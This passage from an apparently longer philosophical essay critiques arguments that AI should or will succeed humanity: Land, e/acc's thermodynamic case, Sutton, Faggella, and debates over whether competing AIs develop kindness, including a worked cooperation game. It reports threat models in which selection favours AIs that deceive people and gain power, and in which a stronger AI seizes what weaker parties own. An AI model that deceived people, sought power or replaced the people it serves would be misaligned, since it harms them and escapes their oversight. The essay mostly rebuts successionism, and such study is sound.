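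Elliot (2005), in *Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value*, describes a similar dispute among environmental philosophers. Some believe that nature as a whole is valuable in itself, partly because natural processes have produced so many things that are valuable in themselves. Critics find it bizarre to base a thing's intrinsic value on its usefulness in producing value.

Land's claim about degeneration would connect the history to a conclusion. If anything people shelter from selection decays, then those who care about kindness have an instrumental reason to keep selection going. But it matters a great deal what kind of selection it is. Muir's hens became murderous or peaceful depending on how he chose which ones to breed from. People can also improve things without killing anyone, by testing ideas and dropping the bad ones. A general law that everything sheltered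 decays would have to cover these cases too, and Land asserted it without showing that it does. (Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* considers what unlimited competition would do to the things people value.)

Land's defenders can give a better answer by asking what else value could rest on. Taylor argues that no other account of where valuable things come from is clearly better. She doesn't think a thing is good just because she wants it or because it seems good to her, any more than a sum has a certain answer because it seems to. She also prefers judgments that apply generally. If dogs were as intelligent as people, she might value them as much, so "intelligence is good" fits her intuition better than "human intelligence is good". If someone keeps asking why, she will eventually run out of reasons, as will anyone who starts from human values.

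This is a reasonable challenge to people who treat human values as obviously privileged. lumpenspace is also right that a universe where humans are no longer central need not be a void, since other minds might understand things and make beautiful things too. But the challenge doesn't support line 5 of Land's argument. If every account of value runs out of reasons, so does his, and intelligence has no more authority than friendship. Taylor's opponent in the comments was content with this. He didn't think every possible mind had to be persuaded of human values, and he asked why somebody who already had them should give them up.

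Pollack drew the same conclusion from Land's naturalism. He wrote that if there is no purpose above nature, he is free to choose his own goals, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. If Land replied that intelligence will eventually defeat those societies, Pollack could accept that prediction and keep his goal.

When a commenter asked lumpenspace what he meant by "value", he replied, with a smiley, that a universe has value if the most intelligent agent available finds things in it interesting. He may not have meant this as a definition. If he did, it weakens his claim that a universe of paperclips would be valueless, because the most intelligent agent available might be the one making the paperclips.

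## Thermodynamics and AI successors, from 2022

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, founded it with an anonymous partner. He wrote as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* published his name in 2023. The founders shared Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but they based their case on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

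### From heat to advice

Verdon set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). It goes roughly like this:

1. Futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy are exponentially more probable.
2. Living things do this, and more of them do it faster, so evolution is a special case of line 1.
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it finds patterns that lead to resources.
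4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
5. So people should help the process along.

The first four lines describe what matter, animals and markets tend to do. Then, in a single sentence, Verdon makes a recommendation: one goal of e/acc is not only to acknowledge this principle but to "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it". He gives no reason to help before that sentence. Later he writes of following the "will of the universe", which makes a statistical tendency sound like the wish of someone who should be obeyed. He also says at first that well-adapted matter turns free energy into *entropy*, which is roughly disorder, but by the time he mentions the will of the universe, he has civilizations turning it into *utility*.

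To his credit, Verdon explicitly stated the missing bridge premise in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said the core thesis of e/acc is that thermodynamic adaptation produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". His main support for this was that people have a responsibility to extend life beyond the solar system because this process brought them here. But the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also helped bring us here, and that doesn't give us a responsibility to cause more asteroid impacts.

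A reader of the notes tested the premise by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor tells her that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil, and he describes the nitrogen cycle in detail. His science may be correct, but it doesn't make withholding treatment good.

### What England's equation compares

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed the idea of *dissipative adaptation* at MIT. It starts from a relation that G. E. Crooks published in 1999. If a system follows some path and sheds heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

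P(path) / P(same path in reverse) = e^(Q/kT),

where k is a constant and kT is roughly the energy of one random thermal jolt. Billiard balls slow down because friction turns their motion into heat in the cloth. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms in the cloth would have to kick the balls at exactly the right moments, which is absurdly improbable. Even a microscopic process that sheds only 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

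Verdon told Fridman that arrangements of matter that acquire more free energy and dissipate more heat are "exponentially more likely". He was comparing rival futures, whereas Crooks's relation compares a path with its own reverse. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, points out that the one comparison doesn't settle the other. To compare two futures A and B that start from the same state, we have to divide one relation by the other, which (leaving out some complications) gives

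P(A) / P(B) = R(A) / R(B) × e^((Q_A − Q_B)/kT),

where R is the chance of going back to the start. Suppose A sheds 10 kT and has a one-in-a-billion chance of going back, while B sheds 2 kT and has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Then A happens about once in 45,000 tries and B about once in 14. B is over 3,000 times as likely, although A sheds five times as much heat.

When two moves are equally likely to be reversed, dissipation can determine which happens more often. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) describes a particle in the middle of three hollows, with a barrier on each side. An outside force makes the left hollow and its barrier rise and fall together, so the climb back from the left is always the same. Most jumps from the middle to the left happen when the barrier is low, because the climb is easiest then. The left hollow is also at its lowest at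 that point, so the particle falls further and sheds heat. The particle therefore goes left more often than right, and this move also dissipates more energy.

Something similar might happen in a large collection of particles. An oscillating force does the most work on arrangements whose natural frequency matches its own, so matter could drift into arrangements that look tailored to their surroundings without any reproduction or natural selection. This may well be right, but Perunov and colleagues treat dissipation as one influence among several. Systems also tend towards disorder and towards states they can reach without crossing high barriers, and reliable dissipation matters more than a high average. They expressly deny that maximizing average dissipation alone is enough to identify a likely outcome.

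A system that has absorbed a lot of energy may not go on absorbing it. In a 2015 paper, England gave the example of a wine glass that vibrates in tune with a singer's voice and may shatter, to warn that dissipation does not always increase over time. A commenter noted this under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum essay on the physics behind e/acc. Marsh cites a simulated chemical system, by England and two colleagues, that settled into states less able to absorb work than the earlier ones. More dissipation can also be bad for living things. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (Baiesi and Maes, 2017) gives examples from molecular motors, daily biological clocks and sensory adaptation, all of which work worse in some conditions when they dissipate more.

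England himself doesn't think that physics distinguishes life from everything else. In Mindscape's *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, he said that a physicist can calculate how fast a cat is moving when it hits the ground, but whether it is alive afterwards is a question for biology. An equation about heat has no term for being alive, so it can hardly show that the universe favors life.

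England's theory also doesn't fit the universe as a whole. It describes systems that receive work from outside and release heat to their surroundings, and as far as anyone knows the universe has no surroundings. Black holes account for nearly all of the universe's entropy. In an example from the discussion of *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a civilization that uses all the energy of its galaxy diverts a black hole to stop it from merging with another near an inhabited system. The merger would have produced more entropy than the civilization does in billions of years, so anyone trying to maximize entropy would have let it happen.

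Choosing a different quantity may not help. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* advised being extremely sceptical of any mathematics that assigns the most value to a uniform gas cloud or a giant random matrix. A uniform gas cloud can have maximum entropy, and a giant random matrix is highly complex if complexity means the length of the shortest complete description.

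### Fisher's theorem

Verdon also cites a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness. Suppose two types are equally common, one leaves 1 offspring per parent and the other leaves 3, and offspring always have their parent's type. The mean fitness is 2, and each type is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1. In the next generation, three quarters of individuals belong to the second type, so the mean is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5. The increase of 0.5 equals the variance divided by the original mean.

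Verdon concludes that societies must maintain variance, and that heavy regulation suppresses it. But selection also reduces variance. After two generations, nine in ten individuals belong to the second type, the mean is 2.8, and the variance has dropped to 0.36. Holding the two types equally common would keep the variance at 1, but the mean would stay at 2. Keeping some of the slower type protects against a change in conditions that makes it the better one.

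The theorem also holds for parasites. If the two types are strains of a parasite, and the second spreads faster because it makes its hosts sicker, the mean still rises to 2.5. If the types are delivery companies that grow according to their scan counts, the theorem describes how the companies that dump parcels take over.

The notes also contain a better argument for markets, which doesn't depend on Fisher. Regulators see only part of a complicated economy, work with crude models of it and may be corrupt, while many firms trying different things can find out what works. That is a good reason to let people experiment when they can recover from failure and try again. It is much less persuasive for a technology whose first serious failure might leave no chance to try again, and part of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is such a technology.

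### A bet on consciousness

Verdon writes that nobody needs to worry about creating "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, meaning ones with no conscious experience, because conscious forms will outcompete them. He takes consciousness to be something that appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. (Whether it gives a competitor any advantage is disputed.)

People who worry about zombies fear a universe full of clever machines in which nothing matters to anyone. Verdon responds with a factual prediction that this won't happen, but a moral argument is needed here. He could have argued that such a universe would be good anyway, or that it would be terrible and people should prevent it.

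Suppose he loses the bet, and unconscious machines turn out to capture energy better. Following his advice to lean into the thermodynamic bias would then mean helping them replace everyone who can feel anything. If he would refuse to help, he values consciousness independently of growth and should include it among his premises. If he would help, he still has to explain why the result would be good.

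### Verdon's answer to Hume

Verdon has replied to the objection that no "ought" follows from an "is". In a Twitter thread, he wrote that the equations of thermodynamics do tell us what ought to be, in the sense of what is probable, and admitted that he was deliberately confusing two definitions. (English has both. "The train ought to be here by now" is a prediction, and "You ought to apologise" isn't.) He then argued that the two meanings converge:

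1. What people think they ought to do depends on their values.
2. Their values come from their culture.
3. Cultures compete, and the value systems that survive are the ones aligned with the growth of the people who hold them.
4. So what people think they ought to do will come to match what promotes growth.

Line 3 has exceptions, since an idea can spread by conversion while harming everyone it converts. Even if line 3 were always true, line 4 would only predict what people will *believe* is good. The Shakers, an American religious community, practised celibacy and have almost died out. This explains why so few people hold Shaker values today, but it doesn't show that the Shakers were wrong. And if a slaveholding society outgrows its neighbours and absorbs them, line 4 predicts that people will come to approve of slavery, which a reader can accept as a prediction and treat as a warning.

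Verdon argued similarly in February 2024 against Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. According to one viewer's paraphrase, in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Leahy said that he valued puppies, happiness and friendship rather than growth. Verdon answered that people like friendship because evolution hard-coded it, and Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer thought the accusation unfair, and it was if Verdon was only explaining why people like friendship. But in that case, his answer gave Leahy no reason to care about growth instead.

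Leahy also asked whether e/acc should want to trigger the collapse of the false vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything. The viewer objected that any value looks absurd if someone pursues nothing else, since a person who cared only about puppies would let farms go to ruin. This is a fair defence of someone who values growth among other things, but not of someone who thinks growth is what makes the other things good, because that person has nothing to weigh against it.

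In practice, Verdon seems to value other things too. He told Fridman that one of his greatest fears is of a few companies and a government controlling AI between them, which he called "the darkest timeline", because people with too much power do horrible things. That is an excellent reason to oppose tyranny, and it doesn't depend on how much heat a society produces.

Verdon's prediction is also in tension with his advice. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that someone who falls out of an aeroplane doesn't choose whether to obey gravity. If the bias towards growth were that strong, nobody would need a movement to support it. Verdon holds that optimism makes a better future more likely, so he must think people have some choice. But then they need a reason to choose growth other than that it is probable.

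### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, keeps the prediction and the advice further apart. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons to think that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organization represents humanity, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
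2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is weaker than it looks, because governments can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. (Those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and giving up AI would be far harder.)

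Sutton then said that succession could turn out well or badly, so he wasn't inferring that it is good from the claim that it will happen. He had separate reasons for viewing it positively. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He also sees this as a major transition in the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Parents can have intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, but designers who do understand it can change it as they like. He said it is up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

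The first reason justifies pride in the discovery, regardless of what the machines later do. Physicists could be proud of understanding nuclear fission and still fear the bomb. The second shows at most that the change is important. Patel answered the third by pointing out that the Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them despite the kinship.

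Sutton added that he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed. He suggested treating AIs somewhat as parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

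Sutton did then endorse one value, that change should be voluntary. This is a substantial moral constraint, and it could count against succession, because an AI takeover that most people don't want isn't voluntary, however intelligent the AIs are.

His public talks have been less guarded. In Shanghai that same month, he said that fear of AI is "exaggerated" and that organizations and people who benefit from the fear are stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). They may be, but that has no bearing on whether the fear is justified. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) suggested seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concluded that people should welcome it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Inevitability might call for courage, but it is no reason for pride, since every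 person's death is also inevitable.

At a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. An argument from evolution can support "natural", but "desirable" is a value judgment that it can't support.

### Worthy of what?

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur and market researcher, argues that AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for saying this in probably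 the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

By specifying a "worthy" successor, Faggella avoids inferring that a machine is good because it wins. On his view, a machine could defeat humanity and still be an unworthy successor. The word still needs a definition, and on his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks researchers how people should define a worthy successor as well as how to create one.

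In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, if they were distinct individuals and not something like a hive mind, and if they had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that AIs with almost any goal would have some of these traits, since even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to build better machines, but that they may lack others. He is unsure about consciousness, which in humans seems closely linked to brain waves. Existing AIs have nothing like these waves. Anyone who disputes an item on this list is disagreeing about what is valuable, not about which kind of mind is likely to win.

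Anyone who wants AI to replace humanity must also assume that people should give way to whatever is more valuable than they are. Nina Panickssery rejects this premise in *Why I am not a successionist*. She thinks building a worthy successor would be worth trying if human extinction were almost inevitable. Otherwise, she would rather see human descendants spread over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and created less total value than a "better" AI would. Most parents would similarly rather keep their child than exchange them for a more gifted one.

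A successionist can reply that this is favouritism, and that favouring one's own kind has an ugly history. That history is ugly mostly because people harmed outsiders who already existed, whereas declining to build a replacement harms no existing outsider. If such AIs did exist and had interests of their own, they might be owed a share of the future, but giving them one need not require anyone to die, as with Bostrom's division of the galaxies.

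## Whether competition produces good values, from 2023

Verdon expected competition to produce conscious minds, and Land expected it to produce ever more intelligent ones. Neither showed that the winners would be kind, honest or fair. Since 2023 several writers have considered whether the winners would have such values if many AI systems competed for money, energy and computing power. Some expect the competition to eliminate most of what people care about. Others reply that kindness and fairness came from competition, so competing AIs might develop them too.

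### Two earlier warnings

The worry predates the current debate. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) called the view that evolution's past progress gives us good grounds to expect more "Panglossian", after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. He thought this record was poor evidence because only places where evolution went well have anyone to observe it. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before producing anyone who could think about its history, observers on the other 0.1% would still see unbroken progress from microbes to intelligent life, just as they would if success were almost certain.

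Even a reliable trend could end, and Bostrom described two futures in which life keeps getting more complex while the things that make it worth living disappear. In the first, people copy their minds into computers and start renting mental skills. A man rents an arithmetic module for his accounts, then a language module to express his thoughts, and eventually an executive module to run his life. Doing one's own thinking becomes an inefficient hobby, and people who insist on it lose out to those who don't. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the second future, minds stay conscious, but humour, music and friendship no longer help anyone compete. The minds that succeed do endless drudgery to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

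Bostrom argued that these activities helped our ancestors under conditions that may not last. Displays such as dancing and poetry may have evolved partly because they are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, and so advertise health or talent. But lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and a software mind could let an auditor inspect it. People in rich countries can also afford hobbies because economies have grown faster than populations. Minds that can copy themselves in an instant could make the population grow faster than the economy, driving average income down to subsistence.

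He also argued that being fitter would not make the minds worthier. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a more general version of the worry famous in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used Moloch, an ancient god said to have demanded child sacrifice, as a figure for competition that nobody wants and nobody can leave. In his account, quoted on the forum LessWrong, competitors for some X find that they can get more of it by throwing "some other value under the bus". Those who do so thrive, and the others disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before but worse off in absolute terms, and the process repeats with another value.

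In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi counts fourteen such traps in the essay. In one, rats on an unspoiled island make great art until the population outgrows the food. A few rats then give up art to spend more time scrounging, and their descendants take over. In another, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter for the waste costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. If every farmer follows the same reasoning, they all soon earn nothing again.

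Alexander knew the world is not yet like this. He gave four reasons: people often have resources to spare, physical limits restrain them (even a slave needs sleep), businesses and politicians compete partly by giving people what they want, and people can coordinate. He feared that technology would weaken most of these. Like Bostrom, he thought only an authority without rivals could restrain competition in the end.

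Bostrom had explained why a single country could not escape selection on its own. If it taxes mental outsourcing to support conscious people and their hobbies, rivals that spend everything on growth will eventually overtake it, so selection will continue between countries. A singleton has no rivals and could keep such a tax forever. Bostrom thought a singleton might be a world government, a superintelligence, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced.

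### Breeders and the wild

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the theory of natural selection to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how many successors they leave. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that don't sell. Hendrycks argued that rivalry between companies and between armed forces will favour systems that replace human workers, deceive people when it helps, and gain power. He called such systems selfish, in roughly the sense that biologists call genes selfish. He also doubted that the usual evolutionary explanations of altruism give much reason to expect AIs to be altruistic toward us, because AIs might gain more from cooperating with each other.

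The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like dog breeding than the selection in the wild that Hendrycks had reasoned about. Wolves had to survive on their own, whereas dogs had to please breeders, who could look ahead and kept the ones that didn't bite. Developers also choose which systems to keep, and their customers generally prefer obedient ones, so even ruthless competition between companies might favour docility. Boudry and Friederich did agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without human supervision.

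This is a good reply, but a limited one, because breeders can select only for what they notice. A breeder who paid close attention to eggs selected Muir's best layers, which turned out to be the hens that bullied the others. A customer can tell that a delivery system is cheap and polite, but may not find out about the parcels in the ditch for a long time. Breeders also select for what benefits them, which may not benefit anyone else. The comparison with breeding also fails if AI systems take over deciding which AI systems to copy, since the breeder's preferences will then no longer be human.

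### Where kindness came from

An obvious difficulty for Alexander's argument is that humans have art and kindness, even though they evolved under the kind of competition that he thought would destroy both. The AI researcher Beren Millidge built an optimistic argument on this fact in a talk in San Diego in December 2025, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026).

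Millidge distinguishes "AI monotheism", in which one AI takes over and everything depends on its values, from "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete and none wins outright. He accepts that aligning a single all-powerful AI is vital, because nothing else would restrain it, but his argument is about polytheism.

Millidge begins with plankton. The sea is full of different kinds, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where we might expect one perfect kind to replace all the others. One reason is that energy used for growing fast can't also go to defence, so no organism can be best at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, other species benefit from specialising in eating or infecting it, and its advantage shrinks. Millidge compares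 this to a coalition forming against somebody who is trying to seize power.

Diversity is not the same as value, though, and Millidge doesn't suppose that plankton have any values. The rest of his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other, so competition favours cooperation.
2. Cooperation collapses if cheating pays, so competition also favours whatever keeps cheats in check.
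3. In humans, this produced affection and friendship, which hold allies together, and anger, which makes people punish cheats.
4. Societies turned these drives into teachable ideals such as justice, honour and charity, because the ideals helped large groups work together.
5. Competing AIs will face many of the same problems.
6. So they may arrive at values that we would recognise.

He also defends envy, arguing that if one member of a group becomes far stronger than the rest, it can ignore them, so the others benefit from resenting large inequalities of power. He explains curiosity as a drive that makes a learner keep exploring. He thinks that animals have versions of most of these drives and that cooperation has evolved independently many times.

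Line 4 relies on the idea that moral rules save computation. Working out whether each particular theft would benefit the thief, once other people had reacted, would take an enormous amount of thought. The rule "Thou shalt not steal" gives nearly the right answer with almost no effort. On this account, moral rules are summaries of game theory (the mathematics of how agents do best when the outcome depends on each other's choices), and people follow them partly because the full calculation would be too difficult.

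Millidge also disagrees with those who hope that slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, will protect what we value. He argues that when selection relaxes, creatures mostly drift at random, and that most directions of drift lead to nothing anyone would want.

He doesn't claim that cooperative values evolve everywhere. He lists six conditions for them and considers how AIs might fail to meet them:

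| Condition | How it might fail among AIs |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | Gaps in ability become enormous |
| Both sides can gain by dealing with each other | Each AI wants one thing for ever, such as paperclips or staplers, so they have little to trade |
| Cheating and deception are possible but preventable | AIs read each other's minds, and norms against cheating lose their purpose |
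| Agents remember each other and meet again | |
| Agents can communicate well | |
| Nobody can calculate everything | AIs work out exactly when betrayal pays, and need no rules of thumb |

He adds that AIs might merge, leaving no separate parties to cooperate. Not all of these failures would be disasters. A world where nobody can lie might be pleasant, but some of the virtues we admire would be of little use there.

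On the first condition, Millidge observes that an AI can be more powerful than any other without being more powerful than all the others together. If most AIs have decent values, they have a strong reason to combine against a paperclip maximizer. He therefore suggests making as many AIs as possible at least partly aligned, and worrying less about whether they all have the same values as long as those values overlap. But he says he has no good answers about what people should do in a world of many AIs.

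### Allies and friends

Readers who replied to *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* mostly accepted that competing AIs might cooperate, but objected to the inference from cooperation to human values.

One of them called the term a possible sleight of hand. Machines might well have coalitions, reputations and something like affection, he wrote, but he saw no good reason to be confident that these would include humans, or even machines able to enjoy them. Companies already make agreements and guard their reputations. This is useful, but nobody should care about a company for its own sake, and he thought a world containing only companies would be dead. (Bostrom had said much the same about companies in 2004.)

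Another reader compared the talk to Schmidhuber's mistake about compression and art. Friendship and democracy may do better than the alternatives that come to mind, but an AI that gets more chips might do even better by filling them with copies of itself.

The same reader said that Millidge's account of moral rules had blurred the difference between following a rule without thinking and valuing it for its own sake. A person may follow a rule of thumb automatically but only because it is useful. As a child, the reader had learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped almost as soon as this no longer served him. Somebody who puts on high heels soon abandons a way of walking that she has used for decades. If AIs cooperate from habits like these, they will betray their allies slightly later than AIs that recalculate every time, because they will take a little longer to notice that betrayal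 has become useful. The reader did not count either kind of AI as a friend, because a friend cares about the other person for his own sake.

So Millidge's sixth condition, limited computation, supports less than he wanted. It explains why an AI might have rules, but not why it would keep one that had stopped being useful. His line 3 is more promising, because human affection isn't a habit of this kind. Evolution gave people a direct concern for their friends, and most people don't drop a friend as soon as he stops being useful. So the motivational step did hold for human friendship. Another reader pointed out that, in this case, the caring leads to the cooperation. For the result to extend to AIs, selection or training must produce the caring as well as the behaviour.

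A broader objection was that no natural force, including slack and competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, and that it did in human evolution. He still thought that many different starting points might lead to cooperation, but he accepted that this cooperation need not involve humans or resemble what we think of as good. This is a large concession, since it leaves line 6 as a possibility whose likelihood nobody has estimated. One reader thought that even the human record was less encouraging than it sounds. He suggested that competition made people good to others of similar power, and that we should also look at how people have treated other animals.

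Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Millidge that human kindness has an evolutionary explanation, but they attribute much of it to accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page accompanying their 2025 book, they start with the way people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. They guess that our ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from enemies. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a brain much like the others, so they evolved a shortcut, which was to imagine being the other person. This imagining was never fully separate from their own feelings, so they felt some of the other person's pain.

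Training an AI can't take this shortcut in the same way, because the AI doesn't start with a brain or body like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares aren't even sure that evolved aliens would be kind. A species that was good at arithmetic before it became sociable might have evolved instincts to calculate how closely individuals are related (50% for one, 12.5% for another) and never have felt goodwill towards strangers. Human values also depended on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian belief in the equality of souls played a large part in ending slavery, and they doubt people would have ended it as easily without that belief.

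The disagreement is about how many ways competition can produce kindness, and neither side has much evidence. Cooperation has evolved repeatedly, as Millidge says, but general goodwill could be rare even if cooperation is nearly inevitable. Ants cooperate well because they are closely related, and many attack ants from other colonies on sight. The affection of dogs and cats is also weaker evidence than it appears, since they inherited much of their brain structure from the same ancestors as we did. Affection in a more distantly related animal, such as an octopus, would be stronger evidence.

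### A game with four payoffs

We can see what self-interest alone supports by working through the game that Millidge's argument relies on. Two AI trading systems deal with each other once a day, and each can be honest or cheat. The table shows what a system gains in a day:

| | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 3 | 0 |
| It cheats | 5 | 1 |

On a single day, the two systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So two systems that will never meet again both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

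Now suppose they will go on dealing indefinitely, and that a gain tomorrow is worth δ times the same gain today. This number, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and it is higher for a more patient system. Each system stays honest until the other cheats, and after that it cheats for ever. If both remain honest, each gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A system that cheats today gets 5 now and 1 a day from tomorrow, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), while honesty is worth 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ shows that honesty is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

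This is what Millidge has right. Two systems that care nothing for each other can deal honestly for ever. (He called a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, the optimal strategy. In fact which strategy does best depends on the opponents. Against someone who always cheats, nothing beats cheating.)

Patience makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each system expects the other to cheat every day, neither can gain by being honest, so permanent cheating is stable too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that cooperation among AI systems in general depends on which stable pattern the whole group settles into, so it won't arise simply because individual systems become more capable. A more capable system may even upset a good pattern, because it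 exploits the others' habits more quickly and so gives them stronger reasons to change.

The threat of retaliation also works only on a party that has to keep dealing with the other. Suppose one system becomes strong enough to seize everything the other owns, which is worth 40 to it, and never deal with it again. It does better by seizing, since honesty is worth only 30. More patience doesn't change this if the 40 is the value of a mine that yields 4 a day. When δ is 0.95, honesty is worth 60 but the mine is worth 80. However patient the system is, it will prefer 4 a day from the mine to 3 a day from honesty.

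This calculation leaves out the weaker system's welfare, so the answer is the same whether that system is left slightly poorer or destroyed. Its welfare enters the calculation only if the stronger system cares about it. Suppose the stronger system counts each unit the weaker one gains as worth w units of its own. With δ at 0.9, honesty is then worth 30 + 30w to it, while seizing the mine is still worth 40 if the weaker one gets nothing afterwards. It will leave the mine alone when w is more than a third, so it has to care a fair amount about the weaker system, though not as much as about itself. We can't infer w from years of earlier honest dealing, because honesty was then the better choice for the stronger system even with w at zero.

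The calculation also leaves out people outside the game. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. In the table, the algorithms' "honesty" would be charging a high price and their "cheating" would be offering a discount, so when they cooperate well, their customers pay more.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful about what self-interest can do. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants humans' zinc to make paperclips. If humans can punish theft, it will trade. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it will take less so that they stay. If it has no rivals but is patient, it will act like a settled autocrat who taxes his subjects rather than ruining them, because ruining them would leave less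 to take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal what humans haven't made yet, so it may have to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is also short-sighted.

In terms of the game, Thompson argues that seizing is usually worth less than 30, since much of what humans offer is future work. This is a useful correction to the assumption that a stronger party always takes everything. But the argument depends on humans making something that the AI can't get more easily by other means. If machines can dig up the zinc themselves, and humans are using land and electricity that the machines could use, a patient AI has more reason to remove them. Thompson also says that humanity does worse at each stage of his argument, and people who survive because an autocrat finds them profitable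 may not be living well.

### Races and locusts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, gave a talk in San Francisco in July 2025 called *Can Goodness Compete?* He thought that earlier writing, including *Meditations on Moloch*, had treated several problems as one, though they have different solutions.

Carlsmith first separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. If parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the concern is for. Carlsmith has no doubt that human *labour* will lose to AI labour in the long run. It doesn't follow that human *values* will lose, because AI guards could work for human parents. So even if engineers learn to give AIs whatever values they choose, we still have to ask whether AIs that serve good values can compete with AIs that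 serve other ones.

They might fail to in two ways, the first of which is a wasteful race. Two civilizations might, for example, compete to settle 100 galaxies. If they race, each reaches 50 but burns so much fuel that it ends up with the equivalent of 10. If both go slowly, each keeps nearly all of its 50. Both would prefer the second outcome, so an agreement each can trust would solve the problem. The same is true of the fish farms. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases, because better technology may make it easier to keep promises and to check that others keep theirs, and no one wants the waste.

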